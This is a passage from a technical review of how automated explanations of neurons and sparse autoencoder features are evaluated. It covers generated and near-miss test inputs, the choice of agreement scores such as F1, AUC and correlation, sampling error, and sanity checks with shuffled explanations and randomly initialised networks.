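For p = 0.1 per cent, this is about 0.5 per cent. In the other 99.5 per cent of tests, the random excerpts contain no evidence against the explanation.

With 100 random excerpts, the probability that at least one contains "2001" rises to only about 9.5 per cent, and reaching 50 per cent takes 693 excerpts. Even then, a single wrong prediction among hundreds would barely change the average score. When the test strings come from the explanation itself, half of them contain "2001" and the error is obvious.

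However, the resulting precision applies to the generated list rather than to ordinary text. If "2001" were ten times as common as "2000" in the corpus, the explanation would be wrong there far more than half the time, but a list with equal numbers of each would still give a precision of 0.5.

### Inputs written from the explanation

Several tests use generated inputs to do without a predictor. One model writes inputs that fit the explanation, and the researchers run the subject model on them and measure the unit's response. SASC (Summarize and Score), a 2023 method that Atkinson and Feucht describe, was an early version. It computes

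(mean response to text written from the explanation − mean response to unrelated text) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the unit's responses. A score of 1 means that the generated text raises the response by one standard deviation. The method needs only a number for each text, so its developers could also apply it to small regions of the brain in scans of people listening to language.

An explanation can pass other tests but fail when a model uses it to write new inputs. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) describes a feature that responds to the idiom "under one's belt" but had the explanation "belt". A model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature. The same explanation did well on natural text because it was close enough to the real concept to pick out the activating passages. EleutherAI had a model write ten sentences for each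 of 300 explanations of GPT-2 features, and a significant fraction of the explanations did not yield sentences that activated the feature. EleutherAI suspected that either the generator was weak or the explanations left out necessary context, as "belt" does.

Generated inputs are much less useful for detecting explanations that are too narrow. A model given the explanation "stop after don't" will write sentences containing "don't stop". All of them will activate the feature, so the test will miss that "won't stop" activates it too. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs generation tests, which penalise broad explanations, with tests on known activating examples, which penalise narrow ones.

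An explanation that is too broad can still pass the test if the generator writes too narrow a range of examples. EleutherAI notes that a model given "the word stop" might write mostly "don't stop". To prevent this, the prompt in *SAEExplainer* (2026) specifies sentences of 15 to 30 words with varied subjects, phrasings and scenarios. But it also requires every sentence to match the description unambiguously, which steers the generator away from borderline cases, where the explanation's wording is most likely to be wrong.

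For image models, a text-to-image model generates the test inputs. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) turns each explanation into a set of synthetic images and compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. One of its measures is the probability that a random synthetic image activates the neuron more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. On one layer of the classifier ResNet18, explanations from two methods averaged 0.93, while those from a third, MILAN, averaged 0.61. *LINE* (2026) uses CoSy as a benchmark.

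*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. It finds the activation level that a neuron exceeds on only 1 per cent of a reference collection of images, then measures the share of generated images that exceed it. For one neuron, the images that activated it most suggested two concepts, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", but could not show which was the better explanation. The neuron exceeded the threshold on 26 per cent of the images generated from the first concept and 98 per cent of those generated from the second.

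Across a layer of ResNet-50, their explanations averaged 86 per cent on this measure, against 58 per cent for the best earlier method. Much of that gap arises because their method discards every concept that scores below the initial average and then recalculates the average from the rest. Without this step, their explanations averaged 73 per cent, which is the fairer figure to compare with 58.

### Near-miss negatives

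SASC, CoSy and FADE's generation test compare inputs that fit an explanation with unrelated ones, and an imprecise explanation can easily pass this test. If a neuron responds to curly coats, pictures of dogs will probably activate it more than random photographs do, so "dogs" would look like a fair explanation. A stricter test uses near misses, which are inputs that resemble the fitting ones but differ in the one respect that should matter. For example, "The bus stop is closed" is a near miss for the feature that fires on "don't stop".

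Huang and colleagues made near misses by swapping single words. GPT-4 had explained one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote sentences such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy", then replaced "negligible" with "drastic". The neuron activated about as strongly on the big changes as on the small ones, so it seems to respond to mentions of a change's size, whether large or small. Of 100 explanations with Type II errors they inspected by hand, at least six failed on antonyms in this way, including one about the word "below" whose neuron also fired on "above".

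Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, make near misses a standard part of the test. For each candidate explanation, their system writes 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. The first explanation of one feature was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the feature mainly responded to informal French. Comparing French troubleshooting posts with English ones would reveal this mistake, but comparing them with random English text would not.

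Near misses, or texts that almost contain a concept, are difficult to produce automatically. EleutherAI found in 2024 that models were not good at writing them. Puri and colleagues take their negative examples from natural text instead, because telling a model to leave a concept out may lead it to include the concept.

EleutherAI also tried taking negative examples from texts that activate a similar feature of the same autoencoder. For example, a text that activates a feature for "stop" in traffic signs would be a good test of an explanation of the "don't stop" feature. But both features may be active on the same text, in which case it isn't a negative example, and EleutherAI had not fully dealt with this problem.

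Rival explanations can also supply test inputs for each other. Atkinson and Feucht describe how the developers of MAIA, an AI agent that runs experiments on image models, compared explanations of the same neuron from three sources. For each explanation, GPT-4 wrote seven descriptions of images that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones. Another copy of GPT-4 then picked, from all 42 descriptions, the seven that should activate the neuron most and the seven that should activate it least if a given explanation were correct, and repeated this for each explanation. Each explanation was therefore used to make predictions about images based on the other two, including some that might never have been proposed from that explanation alone.

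It is best to keep results on near misses separate from results on ordinary text. Near misses are rare in a corpus, so an explanation can be wrong about most of them and still be right about almost everything in the corpus.

### Faulty test inputs

A unit may stay off on a generated input because the input is flawed, even if the explanation is correct. Kopf and colleagues checked for this using neurons in the final layer of four image classifiers, where each neuron corresponds to a known class such as "coffee mug". Synthetic images of a class activated its neuron slightly more than real photographs did, but the two ranges of activation overlapped heavily.

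That result covers everyday objects. Ji and colleagues repeated their test on a classifier trained on satellite images, which look different from what the image generator produced for the same concepts. The average share of images above the threshold was 75 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for a classifier of ordinary scenes, and the averages for the earlier methods fell further. Some explanations are also hard to draw, such as MILAN's "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", so part of MILAN's low score may reflect the image generator's difficulties. Kopf and colleagues reply that an explanation is poor if nobody can picture it.

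For text, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generated test inputs without using an explanation. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. Among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether the new texts were too unlike the originals, they asked people to compare 62 generated texts that had not activated their feature with real activating excerpts. The raters judged 79 per cent of these texts indistinguishable from the real excerpts, compared with 83 per cent for actual activating excerpts.

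So some features respond to only part of what appears to be a single concept. An explanation of such a feature will lead to Type I errors, and rewording it may not help, because there may be no simple description of the part that activates the feature. Tian and colleagues also found that adding an automatically written description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think the descriptions were often too general.

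Explanations about spelling cause a different problem. A language model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters, so it makes mistakes when generating, say, words that contain a certain sequence of letters. Most of the invalid sentences that Huang and colleagues found came from such explanations. The remedy was simple, since a short program can check spelling exactly.

### Wording that leaves membership undecided

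No program can determine which inputs a vague explanation covers. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron fires on a question mark, the first half is right and the second half is wrong. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and wording such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include mozzarella.

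The usual solution is to drop the doubtful cases. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences. Puri and colleagues have a model rate each text as clearly expressing the concept, partly expressing it or not expressing it, then discard the middle group. When GPT-4o rated texts against explanations of Gemma features, it put 19,716 in the clear group and 24,766 in the partial group, so discarding the partial group removed more than half of the texts rated as expressing the concept clearly or partly. Keeping the partial texts would also be difficult because models disagree about them. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o's rating on 93 per cent of the texts without the concept but only 45 per cent of the partial ones.

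Dropping texts for which an explanation makes no definite prediction favours vague explanations. A precise explanation makes a definite prediction about a borderline text and can be wrong, while a vague one isn't tested on that text.

Another approach is to make the explainer write more precisely. Boggust and colleagues designed a small formal language in which an explanation must specify, for example, the exact string "color", any form of the word (such as "colors" or "coloring"), or any member of the category (such as "red"). Explanations in this language were about as accurate as English ones. Some vagueness remains because a model still has to classify what belongs to a category.

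Gao and colleagues used explanations consisting only of patterns of tokens with gaps. A program can check such a pattern against a whole corpus, which makes precision easy to measure, but the patterns can express far less than English.

### Overlap with the explainer's evidence

Test inputs should also be new. Puri and colleagues write explanations from one part of a text collection and test them on another, and Kopf and colleagues do the same with images. Generated inputs are new in principle, but a generator can copy phrases from the excerpts or explanation it has seen.

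Tian and colleagues measured this by finding the longest run of tokens that two texts share just before the activating point. The generator reused short phrases from its source excerpts but rarely whole passages. A generated text and one of its source excerpts shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 3.7 per cent for pairs of source excerpts. For runs of two or more tokens, the figures were 20.8 and 18.0 per cent respectively.

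New excerpts can still be too similar to those the explainer saw. EleutherAI says that explanations written from the full range of activations can be expected to score higher on a test that also samples the full range, because the explainer's examples and the test examples then come from the same distribution. Similarly, an explanation written from web pages and tested on other web pages may fail on computer code or medical notes, and only a test on those texts would show it.

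## Measuring agreement between predicted and observed activations

A test produces two lists of numbers, the activations the predictor expected and the activations the unit actually had. Researchers reduce the two lists to one score, and some formulas can give a bad explanation a high score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tried 18 scores, most of them from earlier studies, on explanations deliberately made too broad or too narrow. Only five of the scores reliably fell both when the explanation was too broad and when it was too narrow.

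### From two lists to one score

Suppose a test has n inputs. Let aᵢ be the unit's activation on input i, and let cᵢ be the probability, from 0 to 1, that the concept named in the explanation is present in that input. Oikarinen and colleagues show that almost every published evaluation computes its score from these two lists. Some studies take c from the labels of an existing dataset, some from the share of human raters who see the concept, and some from a language model. OpenAI's method uses simulated activations as c, after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1.

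The simplest scores need yes-or-no values, so researchers choose a cut-off for each list. Every input then falls into one of four groups:

- TP (true positives): the explanation fits and the unit is active.
- FP (false positives): the explanation fits but the unit is off.
- FN (false negatives): the explanation doesn't fit but the unit is active.
- TN (true negatives): the explanation doesn't fit and the unit is off.

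| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of activating inputs that fit the explanation |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of fitting inputs that activate the unit |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | of the inputs that fit or activate, the share that do both |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | share of all inputs predicted correctly |
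| Balanced accuracy | ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating inputs |

F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Some papers, such as *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), swap the names "precision" and "recall" because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept.

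Other scores can use graded values. Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²],

where ā and c̄ are the averages of the two lists. Cosine similarity is the same formula without the subtraction of the averages.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random activating input has a higher c than a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. If c₊ and c₋ are the values for the two inputs,

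AUC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ P(c₊ = c₋).

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. To compute it, researchers lower the cut-off on c step by step and work out the precision Pₖ and recall Rₖ at each step k:

AUPRC = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ.

Mean activation difference, or MAD, compares the unit's average activation with and without the concept:

MAD = (mean of aᵢ where cᵢ = 1) − (mean of aᵢ where cᵢ = 0).

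### A neuron for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six photographs, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active on the first three and off for the others, so the correct explanation is "pet". These are the scores of four possible explanations, including F1, which their own table leaves out:

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
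|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because all three photographs that activate the neuron show animals. Recall covers only activating inputs, so the bear, the monkey and the flamingo don't affect it, even though they prove the explanation wrong. "Cat" accounts for just one of the three activations but has perfect precision, because precision covers only inputs that fit the explanation. Only "pet" has perfect IoU and F1.

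Oikarinen and colleagues point out that studies that show human raters only top-activating inputs measure just recall, so they could not be used to distinguish the explanation "animal" from "pet".

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

The two tests turn this example into a general check on scores. Each starts with a unit, the concept that best describes it, and a yes-or-no label for every input. The missing-labels test changes each "yes" to "no" with probability one half. This imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test imitates an explanation that is too broad by keeping every "yes" and changing randomly chosen "no" labels to "yes" until the number of "yes" labels has about doubled.

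The researchers then recompute the score with the altered labels. To pass, a score measured on a scale from 0 to 1 must fall by more than 0.001 for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests. This must hold for real units, which came from eight sets of neurons and similar units in image and language models, and for simulated units that match their concept perfectly. The simulated units range from one active on about half of all inputs to one active on one input in 10,000.

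The table gives the success rates on real units for 12 of the 18 scores. The last column is for a second check, described below.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes | 0.81 |
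| Precision | 46% | 100% | no | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | no | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no | 0.72 |
| MAD | 60% | 99% | no | 0.70 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | no | 0.66 |

Most of the failures come from class imbalance, where the unit is off far more often than it is on. For example, a simulated unit might be active on a share γ of n inputs, with positive labels on exactly those inputs. Doubling the number of positive labels adds γn false positives to the γn true positives and creates no false negatives. F1 drops from 1 to 2/3 and IoU from 1 to 1/2, however rarely the unit is active. Accuracy drops only to 1 − γ, which is 0.9999 for a unit active on one input in 10,000.

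AUC fails the extra-labels test for the same reason. It divides the false positives by the number of inputs on which the unit is off, which is very large for a rare unit. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) warns that AUC may favour features with low precision. Balanced accuracy has the same weakness. EleutherAI used it in 2024 to correct for having 50 activating and 20 non-activating examples per feature, but it corrects only for the make-up of the test set, not for how rare the feature is in ordinary text.

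MAD has the opposite fault. When an explanation is too narrow, the activating inputs it misses join a huge pool of inputs without the concept and barely change the pool's average.

Correlation passes both tests on a uniform random sample of inputs, but on a top-and-random sample it behaves much like recall and fails the extra-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations did so badly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

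Tests on generated inputs also have a problem with missing labels. They usually count an image as showing the concept only if it was generated from the explanation, but some of the ordinary photographs in the comparison group may show the concept too. MAD is popular for these tests because the missing labels hardly affect it.

Random label changes may not represent the errors in real explanations well, because those errors are not random. The same five scores also passed when Oikarinen and colleagues used real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Some individual results were weaker than the averages. For the output neurons of one scene classifier, F1 fell in only 57 per cent of cases when labels were missing.

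Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose concept is known, mostly the output neurons of classifiers. They scored every unit against every concept in a list, nearly all of them wrong for that unit, and measured how well each score ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. In the last column of the table, 1 is a perfect ranking and chance is close to 0. The five scores that passed the label tests also did best here, with correlation first. Hidden units may behave differently from output neurons, and the researchers advise against relying too strongly on this ranking of the scores.

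They also prefer correlation to cosine similarity. Adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations makes no real difference to a network, because the next layer can cancel it out. When they did this to one set of neurons, cosine similarity went from one of the best scores in the check to nearly useless, while the other scores did not change.

### A feature that is active on 100 contexts in a million

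Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 1,000,000 contexts, and its explanation fits those 100 and 900 others. Then TP = 100, FP = 900, FN = 0 and TN = 999,000. Recall is 1, precision is 100/1,000 = 0.1, and F1 is 200/1,100, or about 0.18.

For yes-or-no lists, the correlation formula becomes

r = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

which gives about 0.32 here. When a feature is this rare, r is close to the square root of precision times recall. For AUC, the only loss comes from the 900 false positives, which tie with the activating contexts, so AUC = 1 − ½ × 900/999,900, or about 0.9996.

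The table compares this explanation with three others for the same feature:

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | F1 | Correlation | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits exactly the 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fits the 100 and 900 others | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.9996 | 0.9991 |
| Fits 10 of the 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.9999 |
| "Never active" | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.9999 |

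"Never active" scores higher on accuracy than the broad explanation. AUC penalises the narrow explanation heavily and the broad one hardly at all. F1 and correlation are low for both the narrow and broad explanations, but neither metric shows whether an explanation is too narrow or too broad.

Now suppose that the test uses 100 activating contexts and 100 random ones, as in the detection task of Paulo and colleagues. The broad explanation correctly fits all the activating contexts. It wrongly fits fewer than one in 1,000 non-activating contexts, so we expect 0.09 errors among the 100 random ones. Expected accuracy is 99.95 per cent, and more than nine tests in ten would give a score of 100 per cent. But in ordinary text, the feature would be off in nine out of ten contexts that fit this explanation.

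Plain accuracy is nonetheless common. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the interpretability score from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. This score is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports F1 instead, because features are inactive far more often than active. But a better formula can't make up for an unrepresentative sample, and F1 would also be almost 1 on the balanced test above.

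Researchers can correct for the sample if they know how often the feature is active. If π is that frequency, R is recall and f is the share of non-activating contexts that the explanation wrongly fits, then precision in ordinary text is

πR / [πR + (1 − π)f].

With π = 0.0001, R = 1 and f = 0.0009, this gives the correct value of 0.1. But f is hard to measure. If a test finds no errors among 100 random contexts, f could still be as high as 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, so the precision could be anywhere from about 0.003 to 1.

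Balanced tests do have the advantage that occasional mistakes by the predictor barely lower the score. Suppose the explanation is exactly right, but the predictor misjudges 1 per cent of contexts. Over the full million contexts, it would correctly pick out 99 activating contexts and wrongly pick out 9,999 others. Measured precision would be 0.01 and correlation 0.10, both worse than for the broad explanation with a perfect predictor. On the balanced test, accuracy would still be about 99 per cent. Human raters can also lower precision through their mistakes, and in *Beyond Top Activations* they were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. A low precision score for a rare feature may therefore be due more to the predictor than to the explanation, and researchers need to look at some of the false positives to find out.

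### Cut-offs and degrees of activation

Precision, recall, F1 and IoU all depend on what counts as active. A common rule is to count the top share α of inputs as active, such as the top 5 per cent. If the concept occurs in only 0.1 per cent of inputs, at most one in 50 of these active inputs can contain it, so even a correct explanation has a recall of no more than 0.02. Oikarinen and colleagues found it hard to choose one cut-off that suited every neuron. They suggest that graded scores did somewhat better on units with known concepts because of this difficulty and because reducing activations to yes or no loses information.

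Puri and colleagues compute a score they call purity by ranking texts by the unit's activation and averaging over every possible cut-off, so they don't have to choose one. The calculation is the same as for AUPRC, with the roles of a and c reversed. Purity is low when texts without the concept also activate the unit strongly.

Correlation needs no cut-off either, but it gives strong activations much more weight than weak ones. For example, a feature might activate at 10 in ten contexts containing "don't stop", at 2 in ten containing "won't stop", and at 0 in the other 980. The explanation "stop after don't" misses half the activating contexts, yet its yes-or-no predictions have a correlation of 0.98 with the activations. The explanation "stop after don't or won't" covers all of them but has a correlation of only 0.83, because its predictions are the same for strong and weak activations. F1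 with a cut-off of zero reverses the ranking, with 0.67 for the first explanation and 1 for the second.

Both rankings are valid, because the first explanation better identifies where the feature is strong and the second better identifies where it is active. If the second explanation also included the feature's weaker activation after "won't", a predictor could give graded answers and reach a correlation of 1. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the predicted sizes were right, since doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

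### Sampling error

A score from a finite test is only an estimate. Yan and colleagues use a standard result from statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, to limit how far off it can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy on n random inputs lies within

√[ln(2/δ) / 2n]

of the accuracy on all inputs. For 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.14 with 100 inputs and 0.35 with 15. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller.

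The same formula applies to recall if n counts only the activating inputs in the test, and to precision if n counts only the inputs that fit the explanation. Estimating the precision of the broad explanation above to within 0.1 would take about 185 fitting contexts. Only one context in 1,000 fits, so a uniform sample would need about 185,000 contexts. For AUC, n becomes ρ(1 − ρ)n, where ρ is the share of positive inputs. If one input in 1,000 is positive, the formula gives no tighter a bound on AUC with 100,000 inputs than on accuracy with 100.

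Comparing many explanations on the same inputs raises the chance that a bad one scores well by luck. Yan and colleagues allow for this by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates and 100 inputs, the margin for accuracy grows from 0.14 to 0.23. They also suggest resampling the test inputs many times, choosing the best explanation each time, and reporting the set of explanations chosen most often instead of a single one.

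To handle rare concepts, *Beyond Top Activations* samples some inputs more often than others. Having three people label every image for one explanation would have cost about $600, and a small uniform sample might not contain the concept at all. The method therefore favours images that strongly activate the neuron and that an image model expects to contain the concept. It then weights each image by p/q, where p is its probability of selection under uniform sampling and q is its actual probability of selection. These weights remove the bias that ordinary top-and-random sampling leaves in. The method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels. Combining the raters' answers with the image model's estimate, and allowing for the raters' known error rate, reduced the labelling needed by another factor of five. The final cost was 72 cents per explanation.

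Many tests use only a few samples per feature. In *C²R* (2026), for example, a model judged each of 128 features on 15 unseen samples. If the true accuracy for a feature is 0.8, the measured accuracy could easily fall anywhere from 0.6 to 1. The average over all 128 features is much more precise, so a test like this can compare two autoencoders but can't identify their best-explained features.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* repeated the evaluation of the same features with new random draws of activating examples. For detection, stable differences between features accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in scores in one subject model and 7 per cent in the other. For simulation, they accounted for essentially none. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as often as expected by chance. Average scores varied much less. In one of the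 models, mean detection scores on four different collections of text all fell between 0.65 and 0.69.

### Which scores to report together

Precision and recall are the most informative pair of metrics because together they show whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow. Both should be estimated for ordinary text, either by sampling uniformly or by correcting for how the inputs were chosen. F1 or IoU can then summarise the pair, but reporting both F1 and IoU adds no information. Correlation on a uniform or reweighted sample is also useful when the predictions are graded. Balanced accuracy and AUC are acceptable extras, but readers need the feature's activation frequency and the false-positive rate to interpret them.

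Other scores are still needed when one score is high. Puri and colleagues examined the 10% of their Llama neurons whose descriptions had the highest simulation scores. Purity was lower in this group than in the whole sample, and the other measures of how well descriptions matched activations were only slightly better.

The scores also need to be reported in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them, including the cut-off for activation and the number of inputs behind each figure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* adds the text collection, the method of selecting activating examples, the number of random draws, the version of the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Its checklist omits the predictor, which the study kept fixed, but readers also need to know which predictor was used. To assess stability, the paper recommends repeating the test with several draws. It advises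 caution if stable differences between features explain less than half the variation in scores, or if the top features from two draws overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance.

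## Checking the evaluation with random networks and known answers

An average accuracy of 0.87 on a detection test is hard to interpret without other scores to compare it with. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which trains a language model so that only a few of its neurons fire at once, reports 0.866 for that model's neurons, 0.667 for those of an ordinary model of the same width, and 0.605 for those of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The last two figures are more useful comparisons than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because they show what the same explainer and predictor achieve on ordinary neurons. Such comparisons need identical settings throughout, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that pipeline choices change scores more than the autoencoder's design does.

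Researchers make stricter comparisons by replacing one part of the test with something that should be useless, such as the wrong explanation, a random direction or an untrained network. They also build artificial units whose correct description they already know.

### Shuffled explanations and rules that ignore the explanation

The easiest check is to give the predictor an explanation written for a different unit. If the score barely falls, the predictor was not relying on the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, ran this check on 49 GPT-2 features. The main predictor was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of generating text. The average correlation between its predictions and the real activations was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. With Llama 3.1 8B as the predictor, the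 correlation fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both predictors were clearly using the explanations.

A predictor can also score well without any explanation if the test items reveal the answer. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their explanations, stores the results of many fuzzing tests, in which the predictor judges whether marked tokens fit the explanation. In texts that activate the feature, the software marks only tokens with at least 30 per cent of the text's highest activation. To decide how many tokens to mark in the other texts, it counts all active tokens, including weakly active ones. On GPT-2 features, the non-activating texts therefore have 3.6 marks on average, while the activating texts have 1.9.

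Chen wrote a rule that counts the marks and ignores both the explanation and the words. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969 when it was given the number of marks in the non-activating texts, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the explanations. A version without that information scored 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models, but had no clear advantage on a small set of Gemma tests.

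OpenAI's top-and-random excerpts have a similar weakness. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, a predictor given only each excerpt's average activation would have scored 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160.

Predictors may not use a shortcut even when one exists. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that the marks revealed nothing, the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. Chen also did not find that the shortcuts had put published rankings of features in the wrong order. Still, Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items and the score with a shuffled explanation does not. This standard is demanding because a predictor can use an explanation properly and still lose to a rule that exploits a flaw in the test, so it is better to remove the flaw than to require predictors to beat that rule.

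### Random directions in a trained network

A shuffled explanation can show whether the predictor uses the words, but not whether the unit itself is worth explaining. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this by preventing parts of an autoencoder from learning. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder gives the direction that each feature contributes to the copied activations. In one version, they kept every decoder direction close to its random starting point. In another, they froze the encoder weights at random values and trained only the decoder and the activation thresholds.

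The autoencoders were trained on Gemma 2 2B, and 200 features from each were tested on 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts per feature. Features of the fully trained autoencoder had an average score of 0.90. Features with nearly random directions averaged 0.88, and their explanations included concepts as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". With the frozen encoder, roughly 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7.

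The label "nearly random" understates how much learning was allowed. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.8), and the encoder could freely learn when each feature should fire. The frozen encoder is a stricter test of random activation patterns, and its features did much worse. Gemma was also fully trained, so even a random direction in its activations picks up information the model has learned. The experiment shows that a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, but it does not show that arbitrary activation patterns score highly.

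### Autoencoders trained on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, removed the subject model's learning as well. They used five Pythia models, a family of open language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they trained autoencoders on several variants:

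- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Fully re-randomised:** random numbers replace all the weights. In each weight matrix, the new numbers have the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- **Re-randomised except embeddings:** the same, but the model keeps its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input, and the matching weights at the output.
- **Step 0:** the weights the model had before its training began.
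- **Noise control:** the trained weights, but with fresh random numbers in place of the embedding at every occurrence of a token, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

Each autoencoder learned from 100 million tokens of web text. It had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at each token. The researchers sampled 100 features per autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B write the explanations and make the predictions. Their main score was AUC on fuzzing.

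In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the score curves for the trained and randomised variants overlap, while the noise control is near chance. The randomised variants scored relatively low in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits the earlier result of Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The trained and randomised variants still scored similarly with detection instead of fuzzing, and with autoencoders trained on ten times as much text.

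The scores also changed little with the quality of the autoencoder. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues tried an autoencoder with only twice as many features as activation dimensions and only four features active per token. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but its features received similar explanation scores.

### Why an untrained network has predictable features

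An untrained network performs the same meaningless calculation every time. Each occurrence of "papers" enters as the same list of numbers, and each layer adds to that list instead of replacing it. The word therefore remains recognisable many layers later, and an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. In the step-0 model, one feature fires on "papers" in sentences about abrasive papers, essays and a driver's documents. Another fires on "trainers" in sentences about shoes, tennis coaches and machines that simulate patients. These features fire on the word regardless of its meaning, so they are easy to explain and predict.

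Heap and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why random layers need not destroy such structure. Suppose an input is a combination of a few active concepts, x = Dz, where z is a long list that is mostly zeros and the columns of D are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, and an autoencoder can still be trained to look for them. In small experiments, the outputs of random networks with a non-linear step were even easier to encode sparsely than the inputs. The researchers leave open whether the random layers in language models mainly preserve the structure of text or add to it.

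To measure what the scores were missing, they calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the randomised models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise this way.

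High entropy alone doesn't indicate abstraction. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its features fired on many tokens with no pattern, and their explanations failed. The informative features have both high entropy and a high score, which means they respond to many different words for a reason the explainer could describe. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues found such features in the trained variant, whereas scores in the randomised variants tended to fall as entropy rose.

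The measure misses features that depend on context but fire on only one word. A feature that fires on "stop" only after a negated verb has an entropy of 0, the same as a feature that fires on every "stop", although only the first requires the network to combine information from several words.

### Is the test broken?

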